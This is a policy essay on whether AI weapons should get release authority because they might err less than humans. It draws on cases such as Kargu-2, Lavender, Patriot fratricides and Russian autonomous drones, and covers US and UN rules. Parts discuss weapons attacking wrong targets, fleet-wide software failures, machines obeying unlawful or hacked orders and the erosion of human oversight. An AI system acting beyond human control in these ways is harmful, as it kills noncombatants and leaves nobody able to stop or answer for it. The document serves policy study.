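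Operators can fly the Kargu-2 by hand, so its presence in Libya doesn't establish how it was used. According to Connecticut Public (2021), Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, noted that the panel had not made clear whether the drone was operating autonomously. In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021), Turkish military sources said that forces in Libya had used the drone several times but had not let it select targets. The manufacturer also denied it, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Both had an interest in denying it, but the panel published no flight log or recovered software that would prove them wrong. The Libya case is good evidence that a weapon capable of attacking by itself had reached a battlefield, but it provides no usable error rate.

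### Drones that lose their link

Most small attack drones in Ukraine have needed a pilot, who watches video from the drone and steers it by radio. Jamming can cut the link, and hills or buildings can block it as the drone nears the ground. With machine vision, the pilot picks a target while the link still works, then the software locks on to the target's image and the drone completes the attack alone.

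Meduza (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that this final stage is the only one in which either side has used machine vision on a large scale. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, autonomous navigation would reduce the number of drones needed for each hit from about seven to fewer than two.

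Like the Tomahawk's accuracy, this helps hit targets that people have chosen, not choose them. A drone may also lock on to something else if smoke covers its target or a similar vehicle drives past, and neither army publishes how often that happens. Once the link to the drone is gone, the pilot can't call off the attack if a civilian appears.

Ukraine and Russia are now testing drones that choose the final target themselves. Ukraine has tested them in Russian-occupied Crimea, where no deaths from such attacks had been reported by August 2026, according to Meduza. The swarm that killed soldiers near Bakhmut appears to have been an earlier case. Ukraine says Russia began its own tests in May 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine.

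On July 6, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

The evidence that the drone was autonomous is fairly strong. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras and Nvidia minicomputers costing a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for an operator's commands. Ukrainian specialists read the unencrypted data on one and found terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of object to attack. But most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who showed the reporters the wreckage of two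 other drones. The published article doesn't include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

Investigators believe that operators sent the drone to that petrol station and that its software was searching for propane tanks there. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks. So the software doesn't appear to have mistaken a person for a tank. It steered badly, and a skilled pilot with a working link might have avoided the building. But people had chosen a petrol station in a city as the target, and a machine that worked perfectly and hit the propane tanks might have killed more civilians. Some other drones in the attacks failed to explode. Nobody has published how many drones flew, how many hit their intended targets and how many hit something else, so we can't calculate an error rate from the deaths.

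### Lavender

Some systems propose targets for a person to approve. The best-known is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. The details come mainly from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine, and *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026), an opinion piece, summarises their account. Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people to rate almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It eventually marked about 37,000 people. The military approved its use about two weeks into the war, although a check of a random sample had found it was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

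If the 10 percent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. They would make up less than 0.2 percent of the people in Gaza who weren't militants, so a manufacturer could advertise the same performance as a false alarm rate below 0.2 percent. The 10 percent also depends on whom the checkers counted as militants. Gordon writes that the list included people with only tenuous links to Hamas, and a looser definition of a militant would lower the error rate even if the list stayed the same.

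The officers told +972 that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in roughly five working weeks. Such a check might catch a woman Lavender had marked by mistake, but it would miss nearly every man marked by mistake. This is worse than ordinary automation bias, because even a sceptical reviewer would have had no time to examine the evidence.

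The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements. The two sides disagree about what officers did, so written rules can't settle the dispute. Records of how long each review took, what the reviewer opened and how often reviewers rejected a target could settle it, but the military has not published them.

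Gordon describes a second program, Where's Daddy?, that alerted the military when a marked man entered his home, so that it could bomb him there. A more accurate list from Lavender would not have protected the families of men it identified correctly, because people had decided to attack targets at home.

Other systems, including Maven, propose targets or supply the information used to choose them. US forces used Maven during the war in which they hit the school at Minab. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, which combines data from satellites, radars and social media and can alert users when set conditions are met. They also describe a facial recognition system that Clearview AI offered to Ukraine. The company claims to have about 10 billion images of faces, 2 billion of them from Russian social media, but the system's reliability is unclear.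 A larger database is more likely to include the person being sought, but it also includes more strangers who look like that person.

### Why there is no fair comparison yet

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, people who identified targets themselves killed more allied troops than the Patriot missile system did. On March 23, near Nasiriyah, an American A-10 attack aircraft made at least eight attacks on US Marine vehicles that its pilot took to be Iraqi pickup trucks. At least ten Marines died. The pilot had been told that no friendly forces were north of a bridge. CNA attributes 19 of the 109 American casualties in that phase of the war to friendly fire. Patriot caused only one of those 19, the death of the F/A-18 pilot.

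That doesn't make Patriot safer. Two of its 11 engagements were wrongful, while pilots and ground troops opened fire a great many times, so Patriot was probably worse per engagement. But it may have been very good per friendly aircraft within range, since the Defense Science Board estimated that batteries had millions of chances to observe one. Choosing between these measures would require knowing how many friendly vehicles the pilots saw and correctly left alone, which nobody recorded.

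The tasks also differ too much for a direct comparison. People can't stop a ballistic missile without automation, so there is no human success rate to compare with Patriot's nine out of nine. There is also no published error rate for Israeli analysts compiling a list of suspected militants from the same information without Lavender, so we can't tell whether Lavender's 10 percent error rate was better or worse than theirs would have been.

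Lewis's work for the US military shows that judging a weapon by its equipment can be misleading. He found that drones in Afghanistan caused civilian casualties at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft during the period he studied, even though many people had expected their high-resolution cameras and precise weapons to reduce harm to civilians. CNA attributes the difference to complicated chains of command and poor sharing of information, not to the aircraft. If an armed force had fixed those problems while switching to autonomous drones, people could have mistakenly credited autonomy for the improvement.

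Some errors can't be attributed to humans or machines alone. In the Iran Air 655 case, the ship's computer had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing. But Ding cites a reconstruction in which the computer had also given the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew, and reused the old one for a US Navy aircraft that was landing. Crew members who asked about the old number would have been told that the aircraft was descending. If that is right, recording the case only as human error would make machines look better than they were. The Gettysburg case also involved a mix of human and machine error.

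Secrecy makes this record harder to assess. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified. Wood and colleagues say that researchers must often rely on educated guesses about military AI because much of its design is secret. Armies have reasons to hide hit rates from an enemy, but the same secrecy lets them announce successes and withhold failures.

Armed forces could collect much better evidence without giving machines any more authority. When a Patriot crew works in semi-automatic mode, the software and the crew both classify the same contacts. If the battery logged both judgements, and investigators later established what each contact was, the Army could count the friendly aircraft that only the software would have attacked and those that only the crew would have attacked. The crew would have to record its judgement before seeing the software's. Otherwise, a crew trained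 to trust the system would mostly repeat its answers, and the two would look equally good in the log.

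## Objections that a lower error rate does not answer

Suppose a machine commits fewer wrongful engagements than the people it would replace, even when those people have its advice. The case for giving it weapons release authority still depends on the fifth premise, that nothing else about letting a machine decide to kill outweighs the lives saved. It also depends on the third premise, about total harm, which a lower average error rate doesn't establish, because the errors could come all at once and governments could fight more wars.

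The dignity objection is the only remaining one that would forbid delegation however well the machine performed. The objections about responsibility and proportionality limit which machines and missions a government could justify. The rest are predictions of harm, including fleet-wide errors, escalation and the loss of soldiers who might refuse an order. Evidence could settle these predictions, though some of it might come only from a disaster.

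### Who answers for a wrongful death

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft correctly registers their surrender but attacks anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot with a war crime for this, and Sparrow asks whom they could charge when the aircraft does it.

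It may be unfair to blame the programmers if they warned the buyers that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets. If the machine learns from experience, they can't predict or control what it does later, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, but the more freely a machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer.

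Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. If nobody can, he writes, we treat our enemies "like vermin", their families can't learn who killed them or why, and prosecutions for war crimes would collapse. He accepts that accidents happen in any war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible, a group in which he also includes anti-personnel mines.

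Simpson and Müller reply with the case of child soldiers. A ten-year-old may not be fully responsible for a killing, but the commander who armed him is. They hold Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, responsible for killings by the children his force abducted. In the same way, a machine's partial independence doesn't excuse the people who build, license and deploy it.

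Simpson and Müller's account still leaves some deaths for which nobody is to blame. They compare a weapon to a bridge that engineers have built to the required standard. If a flood expected once in 300 years brings the bridge down, nobody has done wrong. Similarly, a government might permit a weapon that attacks one noncombatant for every 100 combatants, and if everyone involved had done their job, nobody would be to blame for that attack. Simpson and Müller accept this only if the weapon puts noncombatants at less risk than human soldiers would.

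A lower average isn't enough to meet that condition. They discuss 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, which means 40 expected deaths. One policy halves everyone's risk, which leaves 20 expected deaths. Another almost eliminates the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million, which leaves 11. The second policy saves more lives, but it is unfair to the million people whose risk has risen fivefold. A weapon would be unfair in the same way if it had an excellent overall record but often mistook the farmers of one district for fighters.

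Heller argues that the law already leaves such gaps. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank has committed no war crime, even if he was grossly negligent. Machines therefore make matters worse only if they cause more of these unpunishable deaths than soldiers do. Involving many people can even help prosecutors. If a machine confuses police uniforms with army uniforms, a programmer may have known about the flaw even if the officer who launched it did not.

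Commanders could be harder to convict. They are liable for crimes they knew or should have known about, and *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a weapon acting at machine speed may give them no warning before the harm occurs. Because they authorised its use earlier, they can also deny knowing what it would do. The paper cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", which would hold the state, rather than an individual, liable for the harm.

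Blame is also only one part of responsibility. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) sets out four responsibility gaps identified by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision, no explanation for the public, or nobody with enough awareness, ability or motivation to prevent the harm. Heller's comparison mainly addresses the first gap. The Minab school strike shows that secrecy can deny the public an explanation even when people chose the target.

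People who approve a machine's choices can also distance themselves from the action by blaming the algorithm afterwards. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) calls this "agency laundering". Keeping a person in the decision doesn't guarantee fair blame either. Hawley, the Army psychologist, thought it unfair to reprimand the officer whose order led a Patriot battery to shoot down an F/A-18.

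The responsibility objection is therefore a good reason to refuse authority to machines that set their own goals or whose failures nobody can trace, but a weak one when a named officer switches on a well-understood gun in a defined area and there is a log of what it does.

### Whether a machine may decide a death

Christof Heyns argued that letting a machine decide whether to use force may treat a human being as "an object eligible for mechanized targeting". This objection applies as much to an enemy soldier the machine was meant to kill as to a civilian it killed by mistake, so greater accuracy doesn't remove it. It doesn't apply to a gun that shoots down missiles, because the target isn't a person.

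In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) also turned from blame to respect, arguing that autonomous weapons differ from accepted ones because they fail to convey respect for enemy combatants, or even convey disrespect. A similarly titled reply, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls that difference illusory.

Heller makes a similar case, noting that a bomber crew at 25,000 feet never sees the people it kills. Britain's Brimstone missile can search for a tank by its radar signature, and American drones have killed men whose behaviour fitted a pattern but whose names nobody knew. Victims usually can't tell whether a person or a program chose them, and some might prefer a machine because it would not kill them out of hatred despite hearing them plead. Heller also denies that the machine decides anything, since the people who set its rules and switched it on made the decision to kill.

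In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) answer that critics don't need a romantic view of soldiers to object. They argue that the machine takes over a role that relied on human judgement. A programmer who writes rules in advance can't know whom the machine will meet, so writing them is not the same as deciding to kill someone at the time. Even a soldier who fires into an area without knowing who is there understands what killing means. They think the law of war assumes flawed people with that understanding, so it makes no sense to judge people and machines by the same standard of effectiveness.

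They also doubt that the machines will be as good as Heller expects. One of the accuracy figures he cites for recognition, 94.78 percent, came from a company that sorts pictures of consumer goods. Another, nearly 95 percent, came from a promotional video for a system that looks for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls.

In his response, Heller agrees that companies' claims deserve suspicion, but asks which argument Schwarz and Renic are making. If they predict that machines will always perform worse, evidence could change their minds. If they would reject even a machine that performed better, they must accept more civilian deaths so that humans do the killing. He says they never explain why having a human decide on each killing would make war less barbaric.

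Heller is right to separate the two arguments, but his demand for a benefit doesn't refute the dignity argument, which isn't about benefits. His example of the bombers doesn't refute it either, because someone who takes the argument seriously could conclude that anonymous bombing is wrong too. Heller accepts that no evidence could disprove the dignity argument.

Supporters of the dignity objection disagree about how much weight it has. Daniele Amoroso and his co-authors, whom Heller quotes, hold that no future improvement in the machines could override it. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser think that cutting civilian casualties from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override it. The second position is easier to defend, because the 9,000 civilians who would be spared also have a claim to respect. But under that position, dignity justifies only demanding a large improvement before a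 machine may target people, not a ban.

### Surrender and proportionality

Sparrow has argued that signs of surrender vary between countries and even between military units, so an attacker has to recognise the intention to surrender. Heller replies that the legal test is what an attacker can see. A Red Cross commentary lists the usual signals. Soldiers drop their weapons and raise their hands, an aircrew waggles its wings, and a ship stops firing and lowers its flag. A soldier who wants to surrender but shows no sign of it remains a lawful target.

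Heller is probably right about the law, but listing the signals of surrender doesn't make them easy to recognise. A wounded man may be able to raise only one hand, and he may do it at dusk, when some networks that detect people in photographs find nobody. A missile that homes in on radar cannot detect raised hands at all. Testers can measure whether a particular machine recognises surrender well enough.

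Other cases require more understanding. Human Rights Watch imagines a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller thinks software might recognise the toys or translate her shouts. But he concedes that a soldier would be better at understanding that the children are playing if the guns look real and the mother's words don't make that clear.

Proportionality means weighing expected civilian harm against military gain. Armed forces already have methods for estimating the harm, and software could apply them. But the gain depends on the commander's plan, and there is no common unit for comparing it with the harm. Heller's example is an attack that would destroy vital civilian infrastructure along with one tank and its four soldiers. One legal scholar suggests converting everything into lives lost and saved, but Heller doubts that this is always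 possible.

This problem is deeper than poor recognition. Developers can train a network to recognise tanks because someone can check which pictures contain tanks, but nobody can check in that way whether civilian harm was excessive. The training labels would have to come from commanders' past approvals, including cases like Hawija, where staff reworked an estimate until it was low enough. A machine trained on these labels could predict which strikes commanders would approve, but could not determine whether those approvals were right.

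Heller replies that people apply this vague rule badly too, and that some cases are easy. If there are no civilians near a submarine, there is no civilian harm to weigh. In harder cases, a commander can do the weighing beforehand and give the machine a limit, such as attacking a radar only if no civilian building is within a set distance. That works as long as the radar is worth what the commander thought. If the enemy army withdraws an hour later, destroying the radar may gain almost nothing.

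On April 17, 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American F-15E crew launched a guided weapon at coordinates for a radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the weapon became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into a field. The recording later showed no identifiable radar. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) uses the case to distinguish three tasks: operating a weapon, judging whether its use is moral, and stopping it when something goes wrong. Software could have steered the weapon and perhaps recognised the church, but someone still had to decide, then or earlier, whether destroying a radar justified destroying a church.

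Proportionality limits the delegation of weapons release to missions where a person can weigh the expected civilian harm against the expected military advantage in advance, and where that judgment will stay valid until the attack ends.

### One mistake across a whole fleet

Scharre assumes that an autonomous weapon works lawfully under most conditions, and asks how much damage a failure could cause before anyone stopped the weapon. He compares four weapons that could all use the same device for finding enemy radars. A flaw in that device could make it sometimes mistake a civilian object for a radar.

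| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Time in the air | Likely damage before someone can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A person, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One wrong target |
| Harpy, a drone that dives into its target | The weapon | Over 2.5 hours | One wrong target for each Harpy already launched |
| Armed drone that needs approval | A person, for each shot | Hours | One wrong target, after which the person can stop |
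| Armed drone that needs no approval | The drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | Wrong targets until it runs out of missiles |

A flaw is more dangerous when a whole fleet shares it. Scharre observes that thousands of people are very unlikely to all make the same mistake, but copies of a program may.

A lower average error rate can hide the risk that machines running the same program will all fail at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 crews each have an independent 2 percent chance of committing a wrongful engagement in a given month. Together they will commit 20 a month on average, and nearly always between about 10 and 30. Suppose instead that 1,000 machines run one program, and that each month there is a 1 percent chance that conditions trigger a hidden fault and every machine attacks a wrong target. The average is 10 a month, half the human figure, but most months have none and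 about one month in 100 has 1,000.

Suppose human operators make 20 wrongful engagements a month, scattered across many incidents, while machines usually make none but have a 1 percent chance each month of making 1,000 in one night. The machines would average 10 a month, half the human rate. But an army might survive 20 scattered mistakes a month for years and still be unable to recover from 1,000 in one night. The machines would also have about a 70 percent chance (0.99^36) of going three years without a wrongful engagement, and their supporters would reasonably point to that perfect record.

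Testing can make such failures rarer, but Scharre doubts it can eliminate them, because small faults combine in ways nobody has foreseen. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a leaky seal led to the loss of two pumps, someone had left a valve closed, a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it, and another valve stuck open. These faults combined within 13 seconds, but the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck valve.

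People don't always fail independently either. Off Sicily in 1943, gunners started firing because one man had, and the Army had trained all its Patriot crews to trust the same labels. Software is also easier to correct after a failure, because one update can fix every copy, while armies have to teach each new class of recruits the same lesson. But commanders were able to stop the Patriot shootdowns after two because people still controlled the launchers.

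Armed forces can reduce the danger by limiting each machine's missiles, operating time and area, or by running different programs in different units. They can also keep a person as a final check. In the American C-RAM system, which defends bases against rockets and mortar shells, software marks no-fire zones around friendly aircraft and a person approves each target. A person may be too slow against a mass missile attack, but in that case the weapon's short range and narrow task limit the damage from a fault.

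### When two machines react to each other

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. Investigators first blamed an automated program that sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken hours to sell, and said high-speed trading programs then drove prices down further. Later research and a criminal case pointed to other causes as well, including deliberate manipulation. Most analysts agree that the programs at least made the crash worse.

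Scharre fears a similar exchange between opposing weapons. Rivals don't share their code, so neither side can test how the two will interact, and each has a reason to trick the other's weapons. Stock markets now halt trading when prices fall too fast, but armies at war have no outside authority that can pause the fighting.

The danger of giving AI release authority may be greatest before a war begins. Launching a Harpy loitering munition is a decision to use force, because it can't come back. A reusable drone can patrol a disputed border for weeks, and a state that lets it fire without approval may lose control over when a war starts. The drone could sink a correctly identified enemy warship while its government was trying to make peace, and a test of target recognition would count that as a success.

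No one has good data on how likely this is, and a government wouldn't want to run experiments to get it. But a state can address the problem by requiring human approval for every shot outside a declared war, except shots at incoming weapons, and it would lose little except some speed.

### Easier wars and orders that nobody refuses

Heller considers the risk of more frequent wars the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons. Voters dislike losing soldiers, and experiments in two Western countries found that support for military action also falls as the expected number of foreign civilian deaths rises. A weapon that reduced both kinds of deaths would weaken two reasons not to go to war.

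He replies that bombers, drones and even sniper rifles have the same effect, and that a ban would also bind a country defending itself, such as Ukraine. He finds it hard to justify exposing soldiers to avoidable danger so that their leaders will hesitate. This is a good argument against a ban, but it doesn't show that total deaths would fall. Nobody has measured how much a safer weapon changes the number of wars, so the third premise remains unproven here.

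The last objection, from Purves and his co-authors, is that a machine without moral judgement can't resist an immoral order as a soldier might. Heller answers that designers could build in rules of war that an operator can't override, so that the machine would never attack anyone it had identified as a civilian. He also doubts that soldiers' refusals protect many people now. In 2023 he cited a list of 20 places where armed groups or governments were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year, and soldiers or militiamen were carrying out the orders to kill them.

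Scharre argues that a soldier ordered over the radio to attack his own side will probably suspect a trick and refuse, and that one given his own base's coordinates as a target will assume an error. A machine may simply obey, which gives an enemy a reason to hack it.

Built-in rules could help against hackers and rogue officers. They would do much less against a government that wanted a massacre, because it could have machines built without them or define its victims as fighters. Such a government now needs many soldiers to cooperate, and some may refuse, desert or talk to reporters. With machines, it might need only a few technicians. Arkin's design would require two people to authorise any change to the stored laws of war, but the government would choose both.

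## What laws, militaries, AI companies and the public accept

The Pentagon's policy and the text that governments have negotiated at the United Nations both require that a weapon work properly and that people exercise some judgement over its use, however well it performs. Neither states how few mistakes a machine would have to make to be given weapons release authority, or whose mistakes to compare them with, as a rule based on performance would have to. The AI company Anthropic and part of the public come closer to making permission depend on performance.

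### What the Pentagon requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Its central rule is that designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that that phrase has lacked a clear definition. American diplomats explained how they read it at the UN talks in 2018. They said the right level of judgement depends on the weapon, the mission and the surroundings, and doesn't require manual control. A commander can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. On this reading, a captain who understands a ship's close-in gun and switches it to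 automatic during a missile attack has probably exercised enough judgement to cover every shot that follows. An officer who releases a drone over a town without knowing what its software counts as a target probably has not.

Testers have to show that an autonomous weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request operator input. If developers change the software, they must test it again to make sure the safety features still work. These requirements address weaknesses found in tests of machine recognition, but they include no maximum error rate or comparison with human performance.

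Under the directive, predictability matters more than a low average error rate. This makes some sense, since a commander who can't predict a weapon's mistakes can't judge where it is safe to use. Suppose crews attack the wrong target in 2 percent of engagements. A machine that did so in 1 percent, but in circumstances nobody could foresee, would arguably fail because it wouldn't work as anticipated. A machine with a 3 percent error rate might pass if its developers had forecast that rate and the reviewers found it tolerable.

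Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. This requirement does not apply to supervised weapons that shoot at objects such as missiles to defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The exemption suits most missile defence, but it probably also covers Patriot, which shot down two allied jets in 2003.

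### Rewriting the rules in Washington

*Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that a national security memorandum Trump signed that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09.

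The government had not published a new version by late September, so the 2023 text still applies unless the Pentagon has replaced it without announcing it. The Post noted that several provisions of the 2023 text resemble passages that American diplomats had just helped to delete from the UN text. This suggests that the revision could loosen the directive, though a government may oppose an international rule but be willing to keep a similar one in its own policy.

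Some senators wanted to make the directive harder to loosen. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence policy bill that would turn the existing review process into law, so a defence secretary could no longer drop it by rewriting a policy. The draft would also spell out what human judgement requires. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control if it failed. The weapon would have to give them enough data to monitor it, and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

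An engineer can test for most of these features, but not for "appropriate levels of human judgment". A weapon could still have all the features and fire without anyone's approval. The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The draft contains one flat prohibition, on using AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, however well the system performs. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed forbidding AI in nuclear targeting as well, but the committee left that out.

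The bill would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The British researchers who studied friendly fire had wanted armed forces to record near misses too. Because a repository for machines would not record how often people make the same mistakes, it could show whether autonomous weapons were improving but not whether they were better than the crews they replaced.

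Gathering good evidence would also cost money, because showing that a failure rate is very low takes thousands of trials. The draft would have the Pentagon's operational test office check these weapons, but the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. Both houses of Congress would have to pass the committee's provisions before they became law.

The Pentagon is meanwhile organising the forces that would use the weapons. Two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Senate draft had called for a similar command to handle training and doctrine.

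### What diplomats cut from the UN text

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision.

A group of government experts met for 30 days over three years to draft the elements of a possible agreement. CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the group's working draft that December, would allow states to use lethal autonomous weapons only in line with the law of war and bar them from making or buying weapons incapable of complying with it. The draft also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

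Performance matters under such a text because a weapon that can't tell civilians from soldiers can't comply with the law. But the test is whether the weapon can comply, not whether it breaks the law less often than soldiers do.

The experts adopted their final text on September 4, 2026, after heavy cuts on the last day. According to Tan's summary of the Post's report, American and Russian diplomats removed requirements that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users consider ethics, and that people review AI-identified military targets before a strike. The two countries had each brought in about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. Yu (2026) reports in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* that the revisions were made in the final 15 hours.

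These details come from one newspaper, which relied on documents and unnamed sources. But in an open meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes to the text at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) says the United States and Russia forced the cuts, though every other government in the group then accepted the result.

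The deletions removed both a performance requirement and a human one. A government that wanted to grant machines authority based on their reliability would have had a reason to keep the word "reliable". The group's chair told the same meeting that the final text still requires people to exercise judgement and control, and to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report didn't reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

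### A ban, limits or neither

At a review conference in November, states then had to decide what to do with the text. They and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted very different things.

| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| ICRC | A treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and limits the rest |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | A legally binding protocol |
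| Britain, China | Further work under a mandate that could win broad or general agreement |
| United States | Voluntary norms |
| Turkey | A non-binding framework |
| Russia | More discussion, but no new restrictions |

The ICRC (2026) wants to forbid autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and to let the others attack only objects that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, while a farmer's truck becomes a lawful target only through its use, such as carrying ammunition. This limit would keep machines from making some of the judgements that are hardest for them. The ban on targeting people would apply even to a machine that recognised soldiers perfectly. In August, the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General called autonomous targeting of people "a moral red line" (The Standard, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*).

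ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States both argue that existing law is enough. Of the governments whose statements appear in the September transcript, Russia came closest to arguing that AI systems should have weapons release authority if they make fewer mistakes than humans. Its delegate said that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could significantly reduce harm under the law of war. He made this point alongside Russia's case against new restrictions and did not propose reduced harm as a standard that weapons should have to meet. He wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

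Turkey accepted the September text with conditions. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey held that the text's references to human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct control of a weapon. It also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

By the middle of the review conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028.

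*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened. The protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on the final Saturday, the text still included "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by 3:30 a.m. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

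The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write it, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this "a significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks supporters will have to pursue one elsewhere. Governments did that with anti-personnel mines in 1997. Most of the world joined the resulting ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

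### A spoken agreement in Shenzhen

Outside the UN talks, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. China said in more general terms that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

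Bessent's version leaves the main question open even if both governments stand by it. A person who approves a single shot is involved in a military decision, but so is one who chooses a drone's search area hours before it attacks. The wording therefore rules out few weapons, though it makes no exception for machines that outperform people.

In November 2024 the White House announced that President Biden and President Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers only one kind of weapon and one decision, and a promise that narrow would be easier to interpret than a broader one.

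### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic argued publicly over limits on military use of Anthropic's Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, by which it meant weapons that select and attack targets with no human in the loop.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the second exception in a statement on February 26. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to run them, and that such weapons need oversight and safeguards that don't yet exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable. The objection rests on present reliability and missing safeguards rather than a claim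 that a machine must never decide to kill, so better technology could in principle remove it.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. He objected to a company dictating how the armed forces make operational decisions. Hegseth then moved to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and the company sued.

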